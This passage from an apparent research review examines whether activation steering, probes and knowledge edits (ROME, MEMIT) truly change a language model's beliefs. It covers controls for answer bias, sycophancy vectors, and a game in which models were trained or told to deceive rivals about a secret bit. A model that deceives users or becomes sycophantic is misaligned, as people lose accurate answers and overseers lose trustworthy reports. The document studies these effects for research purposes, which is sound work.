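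An answer's basin is the set of all continuations that give that answer, and its mass is their total probability. The researchers hypothesised that directions that seem to represent correctness, safety or lack of bias actually track this mass. To test this, they built vectors for Gemma-3-4B-PT from the difference between its activations on correct and wrong answers to questions from SafetyBench and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. They used only questions on which the model already gave the correct answer more probability, so "correct" and "more probable" coincided, much as success and the word "contradiction" did in Yuan and Vlachos's work.

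When they then steered on new questions, the vector favoured whichever answer was ahead before steering, even when that answer was wrong. In a separate comparison, they built vectors from questions on which the wrong answer was ahead, still subtracting wrong from correct. In a two-dimensional projection, these vectors pointed almost the opposite way from those built from questions on which the correct answer was ahead.

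Experiments with probes support the same conclusion. One probe for Qwen2.5-7B was trained only to rank pairs of wrong answers by the probability the model assigned them, so its training included no comparisons between right and wrong answers. On new science questions, its top-scoring answer was correct 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the answer text with the highest average log-probability.

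But probability doesn't fully explain what a correctness probe detects. In a test on maths problems where the model reasoned freely, a probe chose correctly 78.7% of the time when trained on cases where the right answer was most common, and 70.7% when trained on cases where it was least common.

The steering result is also consistent with a vector that represents what the model believes to be true. If a model gives most of its probability to a wrong answer, it may believe that answer, and such a vector would then favour it. The experiment shows that the vector did not track the dataset's answer key, but it can't distinguish boosting the most probable answer from boosting the answer the model believes. Either effect is a problem for implanting a new belief, because the model usually rejects the target proposition.

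### Agreement with both sides

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a vector meant to reduce it in a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. The test presented each of 25 topics twice, with the user taking opposite sides. For example, the user thought cats were better than dogs in one run and that dogs were better in the other. The model had to answer YES or NO and then explain.

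On matters of taste, steering cut agreement with the two sides by 92% and 75%. This alone doesn't show a bias toward "no". It is incoherent to agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, but a model can reject both claims if it thinks cats and dogs are equally good. The results on settled facts are more informative, because steering also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model agreed with those less than 6% of the time even without steering.

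Steering also pushed the model toward "no" more strongly on some statements than on others. On topics where the unsteered model had agreed with both sides, agreement averaged 93.2% before steering and fell by 88.9%. On correct facts with a similar starting average of 95.7%, it fell by 14.3% (this differs from the 20% above, which Buchan gives for the whole category). In log-odds, these averages imply shifts of roughly −4.8 and −1.6. The falls in the two groups differed by 74.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for a random vector.

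Control questions can therefore underestimate a bias if the model's answers to them are harder to shift than its answer to p. The prompt's wording also affects the results. The original prompt cast the model as a friend in casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, the unsteered model agreed with the same matters of taste only 5% of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Yet the vector, at half strength, still cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% drop under the casual prompt.

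These results come from one model. In another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering lowered agreement on the sycophantic topics only from 96% to 85%, too small a drop for Buchan to test whether the effect was specific.

### Changing the answer code on every trial

An experimenter can keep a label out of a vector by changing what the label means on every trial. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, did this in a game where the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Each prompt sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, randomly choosing both the letters and their meanings.

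If K always meant 1, subtracting the average activation for 0 from the average for 1 would leave a trace of the letter K. With random codes, each letter stands for 1 about as often as for 0, so the letters average out. The swapped answer keys described earlier instead test whether a finished vector contains a letter. Random codes only work if the model can follow a new code each time. The models that learned to deceive rivals reliably could do this, and they answered allies truthfully at least 98.7% of the time.

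Randomising the answer codes stops a probe from relying on the letter of the answer, but it can still track the answer's meaning. With allies, the true bit always matches the right answer, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, such a probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The first probe had evidently tracked the answer, or something close to it, even though the true bit was still readable.

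One Gemma model was told to deceive rivals but was not trained to. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, steering along the ally-fitted direction moved its share of truthful answers between 16.1% and 92.9%. Steering along the other direction, which predicted the truth better, moved the share only between 36.5% and 52.4%. A large effect on a model's answers is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents truth.

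In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Jayabahu steered Qwen2.5-14B along the ally-fitted direction on rival trials, pushing the same way whatever the true bit was. Changing the push from moderately negative to equally positive made the model answer "1" more often. Truthful answers rose from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1 and fell from 18.6% to 11.4% when it was 0. Averaging the two groups gives a gain of about 4.5 points, which could be mistaken for a slight increase in honesty. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern more weakly, though Jayabahu's records conflict about which version of that model was used.

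Because the codes were random, steering can't have simply favoured one letter. It may have favoured the answer "1", or changed what the model took the bit to be. The sign of the effect slightly favours the first explanation, since a model that had come to think the bit was 1 should tell a rival "0". But this is weak evidence, because Qwen deceived rivals on only 63.9% of trials. Asking whether the bit is something other than 1 would be a better test. Steering should make the model say "no" more often if it changed the model's view, but not if it only favoured the answer "1".

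### Looking for a general "yes"

In the concept-injection studies mentioned earlier, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" and ask the model whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that asking the model what it is thinking about would not be enough, because a model pushed toward the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having noticed anything. A yes/no question avoids this problem, but the vector might then produce a positive answer just by making "yes" more likely.

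To check for this, the studies used the unrelated questions described earlier, whose answer should be "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports 15,000 such trials for each of two very large models, covering 20 questions, ten concepts, and a range of layers and strengths. Without steering, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions. With steering, it answered "yes" less than 3% of the time to each of these except the one about a special interest in fruits. Llama's only clear exception was "Do snakes have eyelids?", at 11.2%. Steering also made some "yes" answers less common. Without steering, both models answered "yes" when asked whether an ordinary household fire can destroy a diamond, but with steering Qwen did so in only 51.5% of trials and Llama in 30.1%.

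Counting answers can miss a moderate effect of steering when a model is very sure of its answer, so the researchers also estimated the scores of "yes" and "no" from the model's activations. For most layers, steering left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level.

The exceptions were questions that copied the wording of the experiment. At one of the settings where Qwen seemed best at detecting injections, it also answered in 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model, whose conversation it was given, as in itself. The fruit question may be an exception for a different reason. When Qwen misidentified the injected concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, so steering may have made it more likely to mention fruit in general.

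The finding is good evidence that adding a large vector doesn't by itself make a model say "yes". But vectors built by contrasting true with false, or agreement with disagreement, might still do so, because they often contain a component that favours "yes". There is no particular reason for a vector for "bread" to contain one.

### Subtracting the effect on other words

Steering can also change the probability of a correct answer by changing the probabilities of many words at once. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) correct for this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics and medicine that compares the change in one group with the change in a control group over the same period.

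They give the model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and move the activation at its last token along a truth direction, forwards in one run and backwards in another. In each run they measure how much the log-probability of the correct completion, "Latvia", changes from its unsteered value. They do the same for a random completion with the same number of tokens. Writing C for the change in the correct completion and R for the change in the random one, the effect specific to truth is

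(C⁺ − C⁻) − (R⁺ − R⁻),

where plus and minus mark the direction of the push. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forward push raises "Latvia" by 0.9 and the random completion by 0.6, while the backward push lowers them by 0.7 and 0.6. The effect is then 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. Most of the apparent effect on "Latvia" was shared with a completion that had nothing to do with Riga.

Across 16 models and three datasets, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided this effect by the variation it left unexplained. At the highest steering strength, the result was 0.439 for a direction from their own probe, 0.411 for one from the method of Bürger and colleagues, which separates truth from polarity, and 0.155 for the difference of means. The low score for the difference of means is surprising because Marks and Tegmark found that it steered better than logistic regression. Part of the reason may be that Marks and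 Tegmark's measure didn't subtract the effect on unrelated words. They also added the vector at the end of a complete statement, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added it at the last token of an unfinished one.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the absolute size of the effect, so a direction that favoured random completions over correct ones could also score well. A random completion is also a weak control, because "Latvia" is usually the model's most likely answer and a vector that only boosted the most likely answer would show a positive effect. A plausible wrong country would be a better comparison, especially on statements where the model slightly prefers it to the correct one.

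The opposed shift defined earlier is a difference-in-differences, since it compares steering's effect on p with its effect on the negation of p. Repeating the measurement with the vector reversed and subtracting the result from the first would also remove any disruption that is the same in both directions.

### Matching the control to the bias

| Kind of bias | Controls that detect it | Controls that can miss it |
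|---|---|---|
| Push toward one word or letter | Cross-Rule Transfer, swapped answer keys | Unrelated tasks that don't use that label |
| Push toward one meaning, such as "contradiction" or "1" | Cross-Rule Transfer, separate results for each right answer | Random answer codes, accuracy averaged over all questions |
| General push toward "yes" or "no" | Both sides of a settled fact, unrelated yes/no questions | Questions on which the pushed answer is already near its limit |
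| "Yes" tied to a subject or prompt format | Questions with the same subject and format whose answer is "no" | Unrelated yes/no questions |
| Boost to the leading answer | Separate results according to which answer led before steering | Cross-Rule Transfer, difference-in-differences with random words |
| Change shared by many words | Difference-in-differences | The probability of the correct answer alone |

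For the claim that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, a simple control is to ask whether it was German. The model should answer "no" before steering, and still answer "no" if it has come to accept the claim, so any rise in "yes" points to a bias towards that answer. This control would not detect steering that only favours the word "English". Detecting that still requires testing the claim's negation or a claim that it rules out.

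## Why can an edited fact survive rewording and still fail under negation?

A fact edit can pass every rewording and still fail under negation if it only ties the new answer to the subject's name. The name "Darrieux" then triggers the answer "English" in every rewording, and also in a sentence containing "not". Experiments on edited models support this explanation. However, the main negation experiment lacks an unedited baseline, and unedited models also repeat their answers under negation very often.

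### Scoring rewordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual measure of paraphrase consistency. Its dataset has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on". For each fact, the model fills the blank in every pattern, choosing from the answers the dataset lists for that relation. The score is the share of pairs of patterns that get the same answer, so a single odd answer can lower it sharply. If three of four patterns yield "French" and one yields "English", only three of the six pairs agree, and the score is 50%.

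The most consistent model Elazar and colleagues tested, BERT-large, scored 61.1% for consistency, but this score doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. When they trained a smaller model, BERT-base, to give matching answers and left out the ordinary language-modelling part of the training, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% while its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. They therefore also report a stricter score, which counts a fact only if every pattern yields the correct answer, and BERT-large got 29.5%.

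Editing benchmarks use a looser score. CounterFact has two rewordings per record, and Meng and colleagues count a success whenever the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that gives the new answer "English" 3% and the old answer "French" 2% would pass, even if it would say something else. By this score, ROME succeeded on 96.4% of rewordings in GPT-2 XL, compared with 24.7% before editing. On average, the new answer led the old one by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts but by 62.7 on the rewordings, so the edits carried over less completely than the 96.4% suggests.

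Teacher forcing, another common practice, inflates scores for longer answers by giving the model the correct earlier words of an answer while scoring the later ones. It makes no difference to a one-token answer, but it could greatly raise the score for a longer one such as "Illinois Institute of Technology". In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in a more realistic test, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports, and they attribute the gap mainly to teacher forcing.

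Rewordings catch edits that depend on the exact words of the prompt. When Meng and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 XL with a limit on how far each weight could move, it learned 99.1% of the edited prompts but passed only 48.7% of the rewordings. ROME should pass this test easily, because its key depends on the subject's name and almost any sentence containing "Danielle Darrieux" should retrieve the stored value. Rewording is therefore the weakest of the three tests, since negation and entailment can catch an edit that only links the stored value to the name.

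### Steering vectors and reworded prompts

Much less is known about how rewording affects steering vectors. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using seven types of training prompt. Vectors built from different prompt types pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same question sets. Similar steering results are therefore poor evidence that two vectors represent the same thing.

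Braun cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that a finished steering vector often transfers poorly when the test prompt changes. Even within one dataset, the effect varies from question to question, and on some questions steering pushes the answer the wrong way.

All of this concerns traits, not factual claims, so it gives no paraphrase score for a vector meant to make a model accept p. It does suggest caution in interpreting failures. A steering vector may fail on a rewording because it works only in the format it was derived from, and that failure would be weak evidence about its effect in the original format.

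### Editing and asking with and without "not"

Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,000 facts from each of four datasets. All nine follow ROME's approach of changing what the model retrieves at the subject's name. One of them is MEMIT, ROME's successor, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

They varied both the edit and the query. For Darrieux, the edit used either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not English". The query was one of these two sentences without the word "English". They counted a hit only when the model's output exactly matched the new answer. The table gives MEMIT's hit rates in percent.

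| Model and dataset | Affirmative edit, affirmative query | Affirmative edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, affirmative query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Llama, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
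| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 |

After an affirmative edit, Llama produced the new answer for 98.2% of CounterFact's affirmative queries and 69.4% of the negated ones. For the other eight methods, the rate on negated queries was between 66.9% and 76.7%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods are closely related.

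After negated edits such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English," Llama completed 81.5% of the affirmative queries with the answer that the edit sentence had denied. This is odd because the model's old answer for Darrieux was French, so the edit gave it no new information.

Part of the reason is that no belief about Darrieux could produce the output that the negated edit requires. MEMIT looks for a change that makes "English" nearly certain after "is not", but there are many languages that she did not grow up speaking. The easiest solution is to make "English" likely wherever her name appears. The negated edits therefore show that these methods can store a mere association between words. They don't show that affirmative edits do the same, because a belief could produce the output that those edits require.

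This may also explain why Seo and colleagues had little success improving Llama 3 8B's judgements of negated text by inserting negated facts with AlphaEdit, another of the nine methods. With 1,000 negated facts from ROME's data, the model's accuracy on negated statements rose slightly, but on a set of biographies the model got worse at judging ordinary statements.

### Asking for "true" or "false"

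Liu and colleagues also tested the edits without negation. They joined each query to its new answer, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the edited model whether the statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen produced the new answer 93.4% of the time in the completion format but called only 37.3% of the statements true. For Llama, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%.

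The drop is what we would expect if the edit only pushed the model toward the word "English", since that wouldn't help it say "true". But Llama's 64.6% is evidence that the edit did more. The researchers left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so every success is a statement that went from "false" to "true". An edit that only made "English" a likely next word shouldn't have changed those answers.

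Excluding statements that the model called true both before and after editing also lowers the score. Statements that it called true before and false after still count as failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model calls 20 of 100 statements true before editing. After editing, it calls 15 of those 20 true and 5 false, and it also calls 40 of the other 80 true. The reported accuracy would be 40 out of 85, or 47%, although the edited model calls 55 of the 100 statements true.

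A bigger problem is that "true" was the correct answer for every statement, so an edit that made the model more likely to call any statement true would have passed. This seems to have happened with Qwen after edits with the method EMMET on MQuAKE. The model completed only 38.2% of the sentences with the new answer but called 74.1% of the statements true.

On Wiki-Counterfact, Qwen's true/false verdicts seem to have had little to do with how well the edit worked. Across the nine methods, success in the completion format ranged from 6.4% to 61.6%, but true/false accuracy stayed between 12.9% and 18.8%, and the method with the lowest completion success had the highest accuracy. The verdicts may reflect a general tendency to avoid answering "true", which the prompt's instruction to be "a strict fact-checker" could have encouraged.

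Liu and colleagues argue that completing a sentence and judging it are about equally difficult, so a large gap in performance points to a shortcut. To establish this, they would have needed to report how often the same models judge true statements to be true when the facts were learned before the edit. They could also have combined their two tests by asking the edited model to judge "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English". If the edit had worked, the model should call that statement false.

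### How one optimisation could cause both failures

ROME and its successors choose the value to store using a single kind of prompt, here "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" after various random openings. The search that Meng and colleagues describe makes "English" likely and keeps the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes her as an actress. Neither goal involves a sentence with "not" or a question about whether a statement is true.

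Many different changes would satisfy both goals. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that fitting the edited prompt does not determine how the model behaves on other prompts. Whether the edit revises a belief or only links words together depends on the original network and on details of the method, such as where it makes the change and how large its steps are.

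The location of the edit makes negation especially hard. Because "not" comes after the name, the edited layers retrieve the same value at "Darrieux" with or without it. The "not" can only make a difference when later layers use that value. Yoon and colleagues found that a model's correction for negation is often too weak. An edit that makes "English" almost certain requires a large correction.

In the true/false format, "English" is already in the statement and the model has to answer "true" or "false". Later layers must therefore compare the stated language with what the model retrieved at "Darrieux" and produce "true" if the two match. The search did not reward this comparison, so a value that raises the probability of "English" at the end of one sentence might not contain what those layers need to make it.

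Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a meaningless change to the pixels makes a classifier label a panda a gibbon. They think the problem is inherent in any method that looks for the smallest change that produces the desired output. But they infer this from the models' answers and did not trace the computation, so a shortcut in the edit is only one possible cause of their results.

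### How much is ordinary trouble with negation?

Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on the negated queries, which would show how often a model repeats an answer after "not" when it learned the fact in ordinary training. If it does so just as often as with edited facts, the repetition doesn't show that the edit is superficial.

Yoon and colleagues found that unedited Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer under negation in about 71% of the cases it had first got right. This can be roughly compared with the older Llama-3-8B after MEMIT edits, if we assume that all its negated hits came from facts it also got right in the affirmative. On that assumption, the edited model repeated its answer in 71% of cases on CounterFact, 62% on MQuAKE and 91% on ZsRE. The unedited model's rate varied from 57% to 87% between datasets, so only the ZsRE rate is outside its range, and only slightly.

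The match on CounterFact is partly luck, because the two experiments used different facts, prompts, scoring rules and versions of Llama. Still, the models' ordinary trouble with negation could explain most of the repetition on three of the four datasets, and perhaps all of it on two, where even a genuine edit might have done no better.

Wiki-Counterfact doesn't fit this pattern. Across the nine methods, Llama produced the new answer for only 4.2% to 8.2% of the negated queries after an affirmative edit. If the edits had made Llama give the new answer whenever the name appeared, regardless of the other words, these figures should have been far higher. The edits were weaker on this dataset, succeeding on 65.1% to 78.3% of affirmative queries, and models change an answer more easily when they are less confident in it, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

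The low figures don't show that the model had accepted the new facts, either. Liu and colleagues also scored the same queries by whether the new answer was more probable than the old one, and it was on 76.2% to 81.2% of the negated queries. A model that had accepted English as Darrieux's mother tongue should rate "French" above "English" after "not". So the "not" usually stopped Llama from producing the new answer without making it prefer the old one. Llama may have begun a different kind of phrase instead.

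The comparison of probabilities also needs a baseline. A model that has learned that Darrieux spoke French should already give "English" the higher probability after "not", so some of the 76% to 81% could predate the edit.

The format of the query could matter too. Ye and colleagues found that edited models made much better use of a new fact when answering a user in a chat than when completing a fragment of text. The negated queries were fragments, so edited models might do better on negated questions in a chat.

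### Testing the word link without "not"

Questions without negation give better evidence of a link between the name and the new answer. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EVOKE that includes other questions about the edited subject. One edit in the paper changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is" should still lead to "musician". If the edit has only tied "Philadelphia" to his name, "Philadelphia" also becomes more likely after this prompt.

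This happened in GPT-J, where the average probability of the new answer on such prompts rose from 0.63% to 33.45% after MEMIT edits and to 54.15% after ROME edits. On prompts about the same relation but a different subject, such as where someone else came from, it rose only from 0.31% to 0.95% with MEMIT and 2.51% with ROME, so the unwanted link is mostly to the subject's name.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column of their results below gives the percentage of rewordings on which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The other two columns give the percentage of questions on which the new answer was more probable than the correct one, so lower is better in those two.

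| Model | Rewordings | Other questions about the same subject | Same question about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.5 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Finetuned | 98.7 | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| Edited with ROME | 99.2 | 57.4 | 15.5 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 99.4 | 72.9 | 18.3 |

All three interventions pass nearly every rewording. But after MEMIT edits, the model prefers the new answer (the equivalent of "English") to the right one on almost three-quarters of the other questions about the same person. The unedited model almost never does this, and trouble with negation can't explain it. The finetuned model is even worse, because it also prefers the new answer on most questions about other people.

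The link may depend a good deal on how researchers run these methods. Ye and colleagues found that most of the methods inherited a very high learning rate, 0.5, for the search that finds the stored value. At that rate, the search produces vectors far longer than the model's normal activations, and they remain outside the normal range even after the usual rescaling. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought them back into that range. This change alone reduced the unwanted preference for the new answer by more than did MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT designed for that purpose. The result counts against the view that any narrowly targeted edit must rely on such a link.

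Weakening the link to the name may not help much with negation, however. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* reports that, in Llama-2-7B, MEMIT-LTI reduced the average probability of the new answer on other questions about the same subject from 39.09% to 9.06%. When Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT-LTI lowered hits on CounterFact's negated queries only from 69.4% to 66.9%, and it never lowered them by more than four points on the other datasets. The comparison is loose because the models and the number of edits differed. But if that link were the main cause of the failures under negation, a method that weakens it this much should have helped more.

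## Does steering a premise change what the model concludes?

Steering a premise can change what a model concludes from it, but the clearest demonstration comes from models finetuned for an artificial task. In the closest experiment on ordinary claims, researchers read the conclusion from the model's activations instead of asking the model for it. In both cases, they intervened only on the premise, so any effect on the conclusion must come from how the model then uses the premise.

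### Steering the facts behind a science answer

Schouten and colleagues took their items from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with the facts that support each right answer. These facts are the premises, and the prompt labels them "correct" or "incorrect". The premises entail the hypothesis if it names the right answer and contradict it if it names the wrong one.

Before steering anything, they measured how much the premises matter. Their premise effect is

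PE = P(hypothesis after affirmed premises) − P(hypothesis alone),

where P comes from a probe that reads the activation at the end of the hypothesis. The first row of the table gives average readings for Llama2-13b from a difference-of-means direction at layer 15. The second row uses the model's own output instead, comparing the probabilities it gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect".

| | Entailed, premises "correct" | Entailed, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted, premises "correct" |
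|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Model's own words | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

They then kept the text fixed and steered premises labelled "correct" toward false, without steering the activations at the hypothesis. The probe's readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones. Switching the labels in the text had changed the readings by about 25 points, so steering had less than half the effect. A direction fitted by logistic regression had less effect than the difference of means, as Marks and Tegmark also found when they relabelled single statements.

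The probe's readings for the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, so we can't explain the result by saying that attention heads copied part of the added vector from the premise to the hypothesis. Copying would have lowered the readings for both kinds.

The researchers fitted the steering directions to prompts that already contained premises. This was sensible because a truth direction can depend on the surrounding text. *How Context Shapes Truth* compares four models' truth directions with and without context, and finds that they are roughly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle ones.

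### What else could have moved the probe?

A good probe should respond to relevant premises and ignore everything else. Schouten and colleagues therefore define four consistency errors, each expressed as a multiple of the premise effect:

- E1 is the size of the change when the premises are random characters.
- E2 is the size of the change when the premises are real sentences with no bearing on the answer.
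- E3 is the change after denied premises, counted only if it goes the same way as the change after affirmed ones.
- E4 is the size of the difference between the readings after affirmed and denied premises.

As an invented example, suppose a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.90 after an affirmed premise, so the premise effect is 0.40. If random characters raise the score to 0.60, E1 is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If denying the premise lowers the score to 0.40, E3 is 0 because affirming the premise raised the score, and E4 is 0.50/0.40, or 1.25.

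E3 and E4 correspond to two reasonable ways of reading a prompt, and a model can't satisfy both. E3 should be low for a model that accepts everything the prompt says. A model that judges each premise for itself ignores the label, so its E4 should be low.

For the kind of direction used in the steering experiment, E1 in Llama2-13b was between 0.54 and 0.79 and E2 between 0.48 and 0.66 at the layers the researchers tabulate. For directions fitted to hypotheses without premises, both scores were around 1 or higher, reaching 1.80. The probe therefore often responded to irrelevant text about as strongly as to relevant text. Some of the supposedly irrelevant sentences bear on the answer, which inflates E2. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of them was "Difficulty seeing means visibility decreases." Random characters can't be relevant, so replacing "Fog is made of water droplets"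 with "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" should change nothing, but such replacements had more than half the effect of real premises.

The steering result is weaker because the researchers steered only real premises. If steering a line of random characters toward false also lowered the readings for entailed hypotheses, the effect would have little to do with inference.

Steering a premise could change what the model concludes by changing how reliable the model treats the text as being. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur together. In news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects one false statement can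 therefore predict the following text better by relying less on the facts it has learned. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of facts that were either both right or both random. It learned to separate true from false along a line, and became less confident of the second fact when the first was wrong, even though the two facts were unrelated.

The same tendency would produce the pattern in the steering experiment, because the entailed hypotheses are also the right answers to the science questions and the contradicted ones are the wrong answers. If a premise that looks false makes Llama 2 rely less on its knowledge of science, the model will rate right answers lower and wrong answers higher without inferring anything from the premise.

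Steering a model toward a false claim, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, would distinguish the two explanations. If the model draws inferences from the claim, steering should also make it rate the false conclusions that follow as more likely. If steering only makes the model treat the text as more reliable, the model should rely more on what it already knows and rate those conclusions as less likely.

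The researchers applied the steering at the premises' labels, not over the facts themselves, so it is also unclear what the steering changed. The probe's low E3 and high E4 on these items suggest that Llama2-13b mostly accepts what the prompt says about whether a premise is correct. The steered model may therefore have reasoned as though the prompt had called the premise incorrect, which would still be an inference, but from a changed reading of the prompt rather than a changed view of when winter falls in New York. Instruction tuning may strengthen this tendency. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was much more sensitive to the labels than the original.

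The biggest limitation is that Schouten and colleagues measured the outcome along the same direction they had steered, not from the model's answers. Those answers may not have changed. Switching the premises' labels in the text moved the model's own probabilities by only three to five points (second row of the table), far less than it moved the probe, so a ten-point change in the probe could easily leave the answer unchanged.

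### Editing a state whose next value is known

The formula given earlier predicts how much a conclusion should change when a premise does, but it requires conditional probabilities that are hard to measure. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) avoid this problem by using a task in which the premise and a known rule completely determine the conclusion.

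The task is a walk through eight states, each consisting of one of four regions and a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model writes down the state after each move. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the bit also depends on their order. At each step, the move and the current region determine whether the bit flips. The researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each of two versions of this rule, one based on the quaternion group and the other on the dihedral group, both of which have eight elements.

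To edit a state, they gave the model a correct record of the walk up to some point and changed the activation at the letter that reports the current bit. They computed the average activation for each value of the bit, took the difference, and added the part of it that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace at layer 12. The letter in the text stayed the same, but if it stood for 1, the later layers now received an activation resembling the one for 0. They then tested which bit the model started from when it applied the next move.

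The model's next bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral version. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the chosen one, produced a match in about 2% of cases. Repeating the experiment with Mistral-7B raised the match rates to 93% and 94%.

These figures alone could come from a vector that pushed the model toward one letter. The researchers ruled this out with a move-swap control, which keeps the edited state fixed and changes the next move. Suppose the edited bit is 0. The model should write 0 if the next move leaves the bit alone and 1 if the move flips it. A vector that only pushed toward the letter for 0 would produce 0 in both cases. On items where the two moves lead to different bits, the model followed the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the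 dihedral version. Since there are only two possible bits, it followed the actual move about 79% and 84% of the time.

The conflicting-continuation control tests another possibility, that the edit supplies a finished answer. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so by the time the model reaches the current state, it could already have worked out the next bit and stored it in the same activation. The researchers transplanted an activation from a real walk that had reached the desired state but whose next move led to a different bit from the one required in the new walk. If the activation had contained a finished answer, the model would have given the old walk's next bit. Instead, it applied the new walk's move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of dihedral ones.

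Some of the remaining 20% and 10% may be failed edits rather than copied answers. With these rules, flipping the current bit always flips the next one, so the old walk's answer is also the answer the model would have given without any edit.

The same property limits the test in another way. An edit that reversed the bit the model was about to write would look like a changed state and pass both controls. An edit at the current letter could probably do this only if later layers combined the edit with the next move, which is much the same as using the bit. A state with more than two values would still make a stricter test, because reversal would no longer pick out a single right answer.

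Shih and colleagues also let the model write the record itself and edited its activation partway through, keeping only the walks that were correct up to that point. The next bit followed the edit in 90% of dihedral cases but only 66% of quaternion ones, below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance. The final answers followed the edited path in 85% of dihedral cases and 72% of quaternion ones. These final answers add less evidence than they seem to, because once the model has written the altered bit, it can read that bit from the text and no longer needs the edited activation.

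This ability came from training on written-out states. When the researchers finetuned the same model on the same walks to write only the final answer, the edit left its next bit at chance, as it did in the original model. A probe could read the current bit from the edited token perfectly in all three models, so the difference was in how they used it. But the comparison also partly reflects competence, because in the quaternion version the two weaker models showed almost no sign of representing the next bit even without an edit, so they had little chance of showing that they used the current one.

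### A move-swap for ordinary claims

One could adapt the move-swap control to claims such as the one about Darrieux. The prompt would state the claim, and the experimenter would steer only the words of that claim. The prompt would then give a rule, without steering, such as that a film festival gives a blue badge to guests whose mother tongue is English and a red badge to everyone else. The model would then say which badge Darrieux gets. A second run would swap the colours.

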